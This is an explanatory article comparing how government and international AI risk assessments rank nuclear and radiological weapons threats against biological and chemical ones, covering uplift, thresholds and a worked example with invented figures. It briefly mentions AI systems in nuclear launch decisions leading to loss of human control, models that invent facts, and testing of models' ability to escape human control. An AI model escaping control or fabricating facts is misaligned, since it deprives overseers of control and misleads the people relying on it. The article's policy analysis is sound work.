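# How AI risk assessments rank nuclear threats against biological and chemical ones

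## What does it mean to rank weapons threats from AI?

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons are the main weapons, other than ordinary explosives and firearms, that can cause mass harm. Since 2023, governments, an international scientific panel, research institutes and AI companies have been assessing whether AI could help people build or use them. They are mostly concerned with general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which can explain science, correct a laboratory procedure or help plan a project. Most of these assessors rank biological weapons as the greatest concern, followed by chemical weapons, with nuclear and radiological weapons lower.

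That order mostly reflects how much AI adds to the danger, and above all whether it gives weapons to people who could not otherwise get them. A nuclear threat can therefore rank low even though a nuclear explosion in a city would be among the worst things that could happen to any country. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, treats the use of AI inside a state's own nuclear command as a separate worry.

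### The four kinds of weapon

A chemical weapon is a toxic chemical used to injure or kill. It harms the people it reaches but does not multiply. Making one takes chemical skill, a means of dispersal and the right ingredients, many of which governments control. The Cabinet Office's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry in an older edition of the UK's national risk register, describes the best-known British case. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury used Novichok, a chemical warfare agent, against former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter. Dawn Sturgess later died in nearby Amesbury.

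A biological weapon is a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, or a toxin of the kind living things produce, released deliberately to cause disease or death. A toxin acts much like a chemical poison, but a contagious pathogen can do far more harm because it multiplies and spreads from person to person, in the worst case causing a pandemic. Making a biological weapon requires a source for the organism or toxin, laboratory equipment and hands-on skill. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that a novice with a sound plan could still fail in the laboratory.

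A radiological weapon, such as a "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It harms people through radiation and can leave land and buildings contaminated. An attacker mainly needs the radioactive material, some of which hospitals and industry use under licence. The Cabinet Office expects the casualties from such an attack to occur in a relatively small area. Radioactive material can also be used as a poison, as when polonium-210 killed the former Russian agent Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006.

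A nuclear weapon uses a chain reaction to release blast, heat and radiation. It needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either requires large industrial facilities, and governments guard existing stocks. Building a weapon also requires specialised engineering, but engineering cannot make up for a lack of fissile material.

### Uplift, novices and thresholds

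A central term in these assessments is uplift, the help an AI system gives someone beyond what they could get from other tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, measures uplift against public tools such as an internet search. A model that repeats what someone could find in a ten-minute search provides almost no uplift, however alarming its text looks. Researchers measure uplift by running an uplift trial, in which all participants attempt the same task but only some have the model.

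An assessment's result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model that is only as capable as one already freely available could show large uplift over a search engine but add almost no marginal risk.

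It also matters whom the model is helping, and studies define "novice" differently. In the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a novice typically has a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject and an expert has a PhD or more, which leaves people with a master's degree in neither group. Gupta and colleagues drew the line lower in chemistry, where participants had passed at least one college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They set no minimum for the nuclear part of the study because, they argued, introductory nuclear physics teaches little about weapon design.

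AI companies turn these ideas into rules by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's threshold, which a model reaches when it gives a non-expert enough "material uplift" to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", and criticises Amazon for leaving "material" undefined. Gupta and colleagues later defined it numerically. In their study, the model had to improve at least one rating of the participants' plans by a statistically significant margin and by at least a tenth of the rating scale, both when participants planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. A threshold of this sort shows whether a model has reached a set level of ability, but not which of two risks is larger.

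### What a ranking can measure

Severity is the harm an attack would do if it happened, and likelihood is the chance that it happens within a stated period. The UK government scores the two separately in its National Risk Register, the public list of dangers it plans for. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government explains that officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. They score its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and place its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. For malicious acts, they assess likelihood over two years.

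Large CBRN attacks tend to score high on impact and low on likelihood. The BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary from a professional body for business continuity, reports that the 2025 register rated a pandemic as the most likely catastrophic risk and large-scale CBRN incidents as less likely. The UK government has described attacks with CBRN materials as significantly less likely than conventional ones, though still a major threat to national security. Because a five-point impact scale stops at "catastrophic", two attacks can both score 5 even if one would kill many times more people than the other.

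Past plots show that the weapons most likely to be used can be far from the most destructive. To set benchmarks for their study, Gupta and colleagues drew on a database of plots by terrorists and other non-state groups. It includes 387 chemical plots in which the plotters apparently meant to release an agent. Someone used the agent in 214 of them, and 11 caused 100 or more casualties. Of 89 biological plots, 23 ended in use, as did only 3 of 42 radiological plots, and none of either kind reached 100 casualties. For nuclear weapons, the researchers had to count thefts and illicit transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials instead. They found 23, and authorities recovered the material in 19. Ranking by this record alone would put chemical weapons first, but most AI assessors do not put them there. The record is also a poor guide to severity because it includes neither the pandemic nor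 the nuclear explosion that people fear most.

AI's contribution is a third quantity, the change in an attack's likelihood when people have access to the model. It can be small for a very likely attack and large for an unlikely one. It is also hard to observe, because an uplift trial measures only performance on a task, while an actual attack also depends on the attacker's intentions, materials and luck, and on the police. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about biology, where an attacker would still need sophisticated equipment, time and tacit knowledge, which is practical skill usually learned by doing. A 50% improvement in plans during a trial therefore does not mean that attacks become 50% more likely.

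Multiplying AI's contribution by the severity of the attack gives the AI-added expected harm. This is probably closest to what most people mean when they ask which weapon is the biggest AI risk, though few assessors try to calculate it. Pannu and colleagues describe a similar idea in words. They want evaluators to ask whether a model meaningfully raises the likelihood of large-scale harm such as a pandemic, and they consider help with "bioweapons planning" too vague a test.

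Ranking risks by priority is different from ranking them by severity, because priority depends on what people can do about a risk and how soon they must act. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which covers AI risks in general and does not compare the four weapons, separates the two. It calls crime, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing concerns now, while allowing that catastrophic risks could have wider consequences. It recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms and testing before release for harms that are hard to reverse.

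### Three invented weapons

The example below shows how much the choice of measure matters. Weapons A, B and C do not stand for any real weapons, and all the figures are invented.

| Invented weapon | Yearly chance of attack without AI | Increase due to AI | Deaths per attack | Added yearly chance | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 2,000,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 10 |
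| B | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 50 |
| C | 1 in 100 | 20% | 100 | 1 in 500 | 0.2 |

The last column is the chance without AI, times the proportional increase, times the deaths per attack. For B that is 1/10,000 × 0.5 × 1,000,000, or 50. This is a long-run average over nearly all years, when nobody dies from weapon B, and the very rare years when a million people do.

The order by severity is A, B, C. The order by added likelihood is C, B, A, because even a modest proportional increase in a fairly common event produces more extra attacks than a large increase in a rare one. The order by added expected deaths is B, A, C. Someone who ranks B first on AI-added harm can still agree that A is the deadlier weapon and the greater danger overall. With AI's effect included, A accounts for 210 expected deaths a year and B for 150, but AI adds more of those deaths to B's total than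 to A's.

B's lead over A depends on the estimate of AI's effect, the figure assessors know least about. If AI raised the chance of A by 25% instead of 5%, the two would tie at 50 deaths a year. The calculation also assumes that AI changes only how often attacks happen, but the *International AI Safety Report* describes a risk that experts could use AI to design more dangerous weapons, which might make attacks worse. The multiplication is also open to dispute because it treats a tiny chance of two million deaths as equal to a steady toll of ten a year. A planner who thinks a society might never recover from the larger disaster has a reason to rank A higher.

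Ranking by priority could reverse the order, even with the same numbers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer can implement only one safeguard. A safeguard for A would remove all of AI's contribution to that threat and prevent 10 expected deaths a year. A safeguard for B would remove a tenth of AI's contribution and prevent 5. A would then take priority, although B ranks higher as an AI risk.

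### Stated and implied rankings

Some assessors state how they rank weapons threats from AI. In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described the risk of AI widening access to nuclear and radiological weapons as lower than the risk for biological and chemical weapons, and it gave reasons that a reader can check. Many others only imply a ranking through what they cover, test or guard against.

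A document's scope can imply a ranking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on biological and chemical risks but none on nuclear or radiological ones, and its glossary follows the same pattern. The categories a company assigns to risks can also imply a ranking. OpenAI measures biological and chemical risks at every major release but keeps nuclear and radiological ones in a category for further study.

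The amount of testing is another sign of how threats are ranked. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants or expert graders, and nine of them dealt only or mainly with biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that chemical risks have also had less testing than biological ones. Safeguards can also reflect a higher ranking for biological threats. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

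These signs can conflict, even within one company. Amazon's threshold covers all four kinds of weapon in a single phrase, but the only earlier Amazon study that Gupta and colleagues list covered just biology.

An implied ranking is also weaker evidence than a stated one, because how much researchers test for a threat depends on convenience and law as well as concern. They can often study biological skills through harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much information about nuclear weapons is secret, and a government may be testing for nuclear risks without publishing anything. If few people test for a risk, few will find it, and the lack of findings can then be mistaken for evidence that the risk is low.

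Gupta and colleagues tested all four kinds of threat in one study, with 527 participants and an unreleased model, and the results did not follow the usual order. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and biology was the least concerning. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test.

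## How does the International AI Safety Report rank them?

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* explicitly ranks nuclear and radiological weapons below biological and chemical ones, in a single sentence. Eight months earlier, its writers had declined to assess nuclear, radiological or chemical misuse at all. The February 2026 edition again has a section on biological and chemical weapons but does not compare them with nuclear weapons.

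### Who writes it and what authority it has

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and staff at the UK's AI Security Institute help run it. Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim version, appeared in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025 with 96 experts, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026 with more than 100. The team also published two shorter "key updates" in autumn 2025 because Bengio thought the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report.

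Governments nominate members of an advisory panel for the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, but the writers have full discretion over its content. A disclaimer says the report does not represent the views of any government that supported it, so its nuclear ranking is not a joint position of 30 countries. The report recommends no policies, and its findings are not binding.

The report's authority comes mainly from its contributors and the number of people who check it. For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior researchers and the advisory panel then commented on a full draft, and the writers decided what to change. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose models the report assesses.

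The report summarises existing research instead of testing models, so it can rank threats only as well as the published evidence allows. In January 2025 it warned that key evidence about biological weapons was confidential, and information about nuclear weapons is at least as secret. A US Commerce Department official sat on the advisory panel for the interim report and the first full edition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 29 countries that nominated advisers. The United States is not among them, although many researchers at US universities still contributed.

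### May 2024: only biology assessed

The interim report covered weapons under "dual use science", meaning research that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. It assessed only biological misuse, leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear misuse "due to insufficient scientific work". The omission therefore doesn't mean that the report found those risks to be low.

The International AI Safety Report also found that general-purpose AI posed no clear current biological threat, because the few available studies did not clearly show that it helped people obtain pathogens better than the internet did. According to the report, this could change if AI gave more people the knowledge and skills to make existing weapons, or if it made more harmful versions possible. No study had yet tested whether AI helped people with practical laboratory work.

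According to the interim report, specialised AI tools had generated plausible new toxic molecules, and laboratories could already automate parts of chemical synthesis. It was doubtful that this automation would transfer easily to biology, because living systems are harder to work with. The report reached no conclusion about chemical risk, even though automation was further along in chemistry than in biology. Biology ranked first in May 2024 largely because more people had studied it.

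### January 2025: the stated ranking

By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had renamed the section "Biological and chemical attacks". It concentrates on those two because the necessary materials are relatively easy to obtain and related information is widely available. It says the risk that AI will help more people get nuclear or radiological weapons is "considered lower", mainly because the materials for them are so hard to obtain.

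The rest of the section supports the biological and chemical side of this comparison. Restricting access to dangerous materials has long been a main defence against biological and chemical weapons, but some biological agents occur in nature or can be made from synthetic DNA, and skilled chemists can sometimes find alternatives to controlled ingredients. The International AI Safety Report argues that general-purpose AI can help people find such ways around the controls. It describes no comparable way for AI to help someone obtain fissile material.

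The nuclear half of the ranking has much less evidence behind it. The section cites dozens of studies, but the sentence that ranks nuclear and radiological weapons cites none, and the phrase "considered lower" does not specify who made the judgement. The reason may still be good, since fissile material is well known to be difficult to obtain. But a reader cannot trace the judgement to a test, a survey of experts or a government assessment.

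Most of the new evidence since May 2024 was about biology. Expert graders often preferred plans produced by OpenAI's o1 model to those written by people with PhDs, and the International AI Safety Report described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons. The report had not previously assessed nuclear risk, and it now ranked that risk lower without citing any new research on it. Nuclear risk appears to rank lower because concern about biology rose, not because anyone had shown the nuclear risk to be small.

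The ranking also covers only access to weapons. For biology and chemistry, the International AI Safety Report also considers whether AI could help experts design more dangerous weapons or make existing ones with less effort, but it offers no such judgement for nuclear weapons. Because the ranking depends on the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, it is a poor guide to whether AI could help a government that already has the material improve its arsenal. The ranking also groups nuclear and radiological weapons together, even though some radioactive materials are in ordinary civilian use.

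It is less clear why biology ranks above chemistry. The two reasons in the opening paragraph, available materials and available information, apply to both. The International AI Safety Report then says that biological weapons have "taken centre stage" at AI safety summits, which describes where attention has gone but doesn't fully explain why. A better clue is the observation at the end of the section that AI risk assessments often focus on high-consequence events such as pandemics and overlook the spread of chemical weapons and toxins.

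On this reading, biological weapons rank above chemical ones because their worst case is larger, and nuclear weapons rank lower because AI does little to help people get them. The two comparisons are consistent if the writers were ranking the threats by how much expected harm AI adds, but the International AI Safety Report does not calculate this.

### AI in nuclear launch decisions

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* ranks access to nuclear weapons lower, then discusses a different danger, the use of AI in a state's own nuclear decisions. It says some experts fear that giving AI systems authority over launches could make critical errors or a loss of human control more likely.

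This danger differs from that of a terrorist seeking a bomb because the state already has the weapons. The difficulty of obtaining materials therefore offers no protection, and a disaster could happen without anyone intending it. The International AI Safety Report refers readers to its sections on reliability and loss of control. The reliability section describes general-purpose AI inventing facts and failing at basic reasoning, faults that would be far more serious in a system with launch authority than in an office assistant.

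The International AI Safety Report does not estimate how likely or severe an AI-related launch error would be, or rank it against a biological attack. Its lower ranking of nuclear threats therefore covers only one part of the nuclear danger. Someone could accept that ranking in full and still think that AI in nuclear command was the most dangerous of the weapons risks the report mentions.

A third nuclear connection is in the section on hacking, which cites Stuxnet as an example of a cyberattack that caused physical damage. Stuxnet was malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear facilities by interfering with industrial hardware. According to the report, there was no known public evidence that anyone had used AI to automate or escalate such attacks on working systems.

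### The key updates and the 2026 edition

The first key update, in October 2025, covered selected areas with significant new evidence. In its only section on weapons, "Biological risk", the *International AI Safety Report* stated that AI systems could soon help users develop biological weapons, but called the evidence limited and contested. It mentioned chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons only when describing the safeguards that developers had added to new models.

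Those descriptions are weak evidence of nuclear risk, because writers sometimes use "CBRN" for findings about fewer than four kinds of weapon. For example, in October the *International AI Safety Report* team wrote that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had knowledge of CBRN risks that reached the level of an early warning sign. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described the same model as triggering an alert for chemical and biological risk.

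The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted only two key updates when it revised its web page, *Second key update* (2025), in June 2026.

The February 2026 edition again includes chemistry in the title of its weapons section, but the text is still mostly about biology. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the steps in developing a biological weapon but not a chemical one, and they chart the growing number of AI tools for biology. Citing documents from AI developers, they list the more limited testing of chemical risks as a gap in the evidence. They do not say whether they consider chemical weapons a smaller risk or only a less studied one.

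The International AI Safety Report 2026 also makes more cautious claims about materials. In January 2025, the relative ease of obtaining materials was a reason to focus on biological and chemical weapons. A year later, Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to judge how much material barriers hold back people seeking these weapons, and that some experts see regulated materials, equipment and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices. This does not contradict the earlier ranking, because biological and chemical materials may well be easier to get than fissile material, but it does make the difference look smaller.

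The 2026 report's weapons section mentions nuclear weapons only when describing Anthropic's safety policy, which covers all four kinds of weapon. The 2025 report had linked the problem of launch decisions to its section on reliability. In the 2026 report, that section discusses failures in fields such as medicine, law and software and does not mention nuclear command.

### Why the comparison may have disappeared

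The simplest explanation is a narrower scope. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the team had limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. However, the team's note explaining this change does not mention nuclear weapons when it gives examples of what the previous edition also covered, which are bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

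The original sentence explained why the 2025 section on dangerous science would cover only two of the four weapons, and it may never have been meant as a lasting verdict. Once the team had settled on a section about biological and chemical risks, the explanation was easy to cut. The 2026 edition's list of evidence gaps fits this account. It includes chemistry but omits nuclear misuse, which could have been listed there if the team had wanted to treat it as a neglected part of the same subject.

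The narrower scope could also reflect the old ranking. If a lack of fissile material is what stops people from building a nuclear weapon, a more capable model changes little, and nuclear misuse would not count as a risk arising at the frontier of AI. The International AI Safety Report could then have left it out because its writers still agreed with the 2025 judgement. The report does not say so, and the omission could also mean that nobody on the team had looked at the question again.

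A lack of new evidence may also explain why the weapons section of the 2026 report gives no verdict on nuclear risk. The report draws on material published before December 2025 and records what had changed in each area since the previous edition. For weapons, it describes more capable AI research assistants and new studies suggesting that AI gives more help than the internet alone. It would probably have included a major study of nuclear uplift if one had been published. But the evidence was also thin when the 2024 report called the nuclear risk unassessed and the 2025 report ranked it lower, so thin evidence alone cannot show which of the three treatments was right.

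The 2026 team might also have left nuclear weapons to another body. It wanted to complement the work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. That panel released a preliminary report in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists security among the report's seven subject areas but mentions no particular kind of weapon, so there is little sign that the team deliberately handed the topic over.

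The least likely explanation is that the writers changed their minds, because the 2026 weapons section contains no argument that nuclear access has become a greater concern. Bengio and colleagues also caution that their chapter on risks is not exhaustive and that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely or severe. By the same logic, omitting a risk does not mean it is unlikely or mild. Anyone who cites the report for a low nuclear ranking is relying on a judgement from a text finished on 5 December 2024, before most of the models discussed in the 2026 edition existed.

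## How do government assessments rank them?

Few governments have said how they rank the four weapons as AI risks. Most of their public documents focus on biological weapons, usually together with chemical ones, and either leave out nuclear weapons or only name them in a list. This is partly because different agencies handle different weapons. In the United States, the Department of Energy is responsible for testing AI models for nuclear risks, and much of its work is secret. The agencies that publish more about AI and weapons mostly write about chemistry and biology.

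### The Homeland Security report of 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security gives the clearest public explanation of this focus in a report on AI and CBRN threats. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for the report, and the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote it. According to MeriTalk, the office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024 but didn't publish it until 21 June.

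The title names all four kinds of threat, but the content is narrower. Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) reported in April that officials had identified types of AI model that might enable or worsen biological or chemical threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led the office, mentioned only those two threats in the press release. The headline of CDO Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI's Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024) also includes nuclear threats, but the article describes a focus on chemical and biological agents.

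Many of the recommendations are also about chemistry and biology. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office wanted criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as genetic sequences linked to disease or toxicity, out of public databases that developers could use to train AI. The office also suggested that biological laboratories put an official in charge of the point where digital designs become physical materials. A few proposals, including training for people who test models and common rules for classifying information about AI and CBRN weapons, cover all four threats.

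In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Nover asked Callahan which of the four threats was most urgent. Callahan did not want to reveal "too many secrets" but said the office had concentrated on chemistry and biology because AI-driven innovation was further along in those fields and some AI models already contained chemical and biological formulas. The Department of Energy, which specialises in radiological and nuclear threats, was writing a separate classified report.

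The claim that AI was further along in chemistry and biology is about timing. Nover suggested to Callahan that the choice had less to do with severity than with what the country would face soonest. Callahan replied that every threat from weapons of mass destruction is unlikely but severe, and that the office always worried about all of them, but that AI was "more mature" in chemistry and biology. This was a relative judgement; according to Axios' *DHS*, the office itself warned that some chemical and biological models often failed or made things up. If AI became as useful in nuclear engineering as it was in chemistry in 2024, the argument from timing would no longer favour chemistry.

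Callahan told Nover that the data inside a model mattered more than whether the developer had released the model openly, and that biological and chemical data were already public. Governments keep many details of nuclear weapons secret, so developers are less likely to have trained a model on them. Callahan did not make that comparison, but it would be a reason to expect a chatbot to know more about toxic chemicals than about bomb design.

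The Department of Energy wrote a separate report because nuclear risk is its responsibility, so the existence of that report isn't evidence of how dangerous the nuclear threat is. Callahan's office would have had reason to leave the subject to the department whether it found AI's contribution to nuclear risk negligible or alarming.

Callahan did not mention fissile material, which is central to the case for ranking nuclear weapons lower. Callahan's remark that physically creating these threats "remains hard" applied to weapons of mass destruction in general. The office therefore stated a focus, based on timing and responsibility, without ranking the weapons by danger. Callahan also did not say whether chemical or biological weapons worried the office more.

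Some of the focus may have come from the White House. Callahan and MeriTalk both described the President's request as covering all four threats, but Axios described it as a request to assess the risk of AI being used to develop biological weapons. The finished report's broadest warning treats the threats together. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes officials as writing that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making attackers better at planning and carrying out CBRN attacks.

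### How the United States divided the testing

In October 2024 the White House (2024) divided the work in a similar way in its National Security Memorandum on AI. It assigned voluntary, unclassified tests of new models before release to the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body within the Commerce Department. Those tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and models' ability to act on their own, but not nuclear risk. The memorandum assigned nuclear and radiological testing to the Department of Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons and nuclear security.

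| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests | Deadlines, counted from the memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan them together; Energy runs a pilot project | 180 days to test at least two models; 210 days for the plan; 270 days for the pilot |
| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | NNSA | 120 days to develop a way of testing; 180 days for the first evaluations |
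| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency | 120 days to develop classified tests; 180 days for the institute to test at least two models |

Lawfare describes the split more simply, with Homeland Security responsible for chemical and biological threats. Under the memorandum, the Department of Energy, best known for its nuclear work, also had a large part in chemical and biological testing. It provided the facilities for classified tests, while Homeland Security shared the planning and supplied expertise.

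Secrecy probably explains much of this arrangement. US law classes information about nuclear weapon design as "restricted data" and limits access to it. Testers need access to such information to check whether a model has worked out a nuclear secret. The White House therefore told NNSA to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests and to arrange secure transfer of companies' models to them. NNSA would test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more capable.

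The Department of Energy also had to recommend any steps needed to prevent the release of restricted data. A model could reveal such data without giving a terrorist much practical help, so even a serious finding about restricted data would not necessarily mean that a nuclear attack had become more likely.

The nuclear deadline came first, which is not the usual order of concern. NNSA had 120 days to develop a way of testing for nuclear risks, while the agencies had 210 days just to plan classified chemical and biological tests. The nuclear work may have been easier to start because NNSA already had staff and laboratories that could handle nuclear secrets. The chemical and biological plan also had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons.

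Apart from testing, the White House asked for many more measures on chemistry and biology than on nuclear weapons. It wanted tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA, standards for publishing scientific models and data, and guidance on the risks of computational research. These measures imply a higher priority for chemistry and biology, although part of the reason may be that governments already had tight controls on nuclear materials.

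Little of the government's assessment of nuclear threats is public. The memorandum required the Department of Energy to send the President an assessment at least once a year, but did not require a public version. All the deadlines fell after President Trump took office in January 2025.

Civilian agencies' work has been more visible. In *NIST narrows in on risks related to chem-bio AI models*, FedScoop reported that the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was asking the public for information about AI models designed for chemistry and biology. NIST later published draft guidance on misuse, with one appendix on chemical and biological risks and another on hacking.

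The AI Safety Institute set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, which brought in experts from the Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency. According to NIST, it had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Government Technology reports that its subjects include radiological as well as chemical and biological security.

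### The AI Action Plan and the renamed institute

Biosecurity is the only weapons-related subject with its own heading ("Invest in Biosecurity") in the Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The preceding section, on testing advanced models for national security risks, treats the weapons as a group. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this section covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

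Summaries of the plan can make it look more focused on biology than it is. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, which covers only biosecurity, describes the government's testing centre as working with agencies that have "relevant expertise in biological risks". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* describes the same partners as agencies specialising in hacking and in all five kinds of weapon.

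The separate heading still implies a higher priority for biology. The government likely chose it partly because it had a specific measure to propose, screening orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA can check what was ordered and who ordered it, which gives officials a chance to stop an attacker early. The plan's structure therefore reflects what the government thought it could do about the risk as well as how dangerous it thought the risk was.

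The testing centre named in the plan is the former AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In a background paper for a hearing, the House Science Committee (2026) lists the centre's tasks, including unclassified tests for national security risks "such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

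The centre has since changed its name again, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence", but it has kept that list. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the three subjects as examples of the "demonstrable risks" on which the centre will focus. Nuclear risk may be missing because the 2024 memorandum kept it out of the institute's remit. That is a simpler explanation than officials considering nuclear risk speculative, which the word "demonstrable" could suggest. NIST also says the centre coordinates its evaluations with the Department of Energy. The centre's focus is therefore weak evidence about how the US government as a whole ranks the weapons.

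### Britain's papers and the Bletchley Declaration

Britain published its own assessments in October 2023, just before it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), the UK government said this was its first published report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. The report's sources included intelligence assessments.

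The main paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, covers biological and chemical weapons in its section on misuse. Officials wrote that AI's current effect on those risks was "still limited" and that experts disagreed about how large the danger to biosecurity would become. No study had yet properly tested whether AI helped more than a web search.

The discussion paper partly explains the focus. Officials thought AI posed a particular risk where the supply chains for biological and chemical materials already had weaknesses. They did not compare these supply chains with the controls on nuclear material, and they cautioned that they had chosen only a few kinds of misuse and did not mean to play down the others. They therefore only implied a ranking of nuclear threats, and their caution weakens it further.

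The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a shorter annex to the discussion paper, ranks risks explicitly and considers both likelihood and harm. Officials judged that digital risks such as hacking and fraud were the most likely to occur and would have the highest impact up to 2025. They expected political risks, such as disinformation, to become as significant. The ranking covers only about 18 months, and over such a short period common crimes will tend to rank above rare attacks.

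The same annex warns that AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about physical attacks, "including for chemical, biological and radiological weapons". The list omits nuclear weapons, which most assessments group with radiological ones. The annex's exclusion of military uses of AI does not explain the omission, because the passage is about groups outside any government. Officials may have thought that no such group could build a nuclear weapon with AI's help. That would fit their view that physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (at least 95% on the annex's probability scale) continue to obstruct sophisticated attacks.

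Officials also warned that the other barriers, including equipment and tacit knowledge, had been falling and that AI could speed this up. They did not say whether the barriers were falling faster for some weapons than for others.

A third paper, from the UK government, used five invented scenarios to help officials plan. In one, powerful AI has become freely available, and by 2030 intelligence services are noticing terrorist groups trying to develop biological weapons with it. All five scenarios are difficult by design, and the paper states that they are not predictions. Officials thought of biological weapons when they wanted a severe case, but this is not evidence that a biological attack is more likely than a nuclear one.

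At the summit, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed on an even shorter list. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they said they were "especially concerned" about risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration does not mention weapons of any kind. It implies that biology comes first, but gives no reason for choosing it. The choice may also reflect what so many governments were willing to endorse.

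In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), the group on misuse concluded that the latest models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to design biological or chemical weapons. The group had been asked to discuss risks that included biosecurity and cybersecurity, which partly determined its focus.

### What Britain's AI Security Institute tests

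The UK AI Security Institute, which began work in November 2023, has made chemistry and biology one of its main subjects. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* gives three criteria for choosing which risks to study: they could cause severe, widespread harm or threaten national security, the most advanced AI makes them particularly worse, and a government body is well placed to reduce them. The agenda lists hacking and chemical-biological risks among the most serious emerging risks.

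Nuclear weapons would easily meet the institute's requirement for severe harm. If the institute applied its criteria to them, it presumably decided that AI adds too little to the threat or that the work was not its responsibility. It has not published its reasoning, and it withholds details of its research on "dual-use science". Its choice of chemistry and biology therefore implies a ranking that combines danger, AI's contribution and responsibility, but outsiders cannot tell how much each factor counted.

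The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced AI systems by December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the areas it tests, which include hacking, chemistry and biology, and models' ability to escape human control. None of the listed areas is nuclear or radiological. The institute reports that models now beat experts with PhDs on some chemistry and biology tasks, but it publishes no nuclear result for comparison.

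In Britain, too, responsibility for the weapons lies outside the science and technology department, which includes the AI Security Institute. The technology minister told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), that the Home Office, Foreign Office, Cabinet Office and Ministry of Defence manage CBRN risks between them and define the thresholds for harm. The science and technology department does not set thresholds for risks that belong to other departments.

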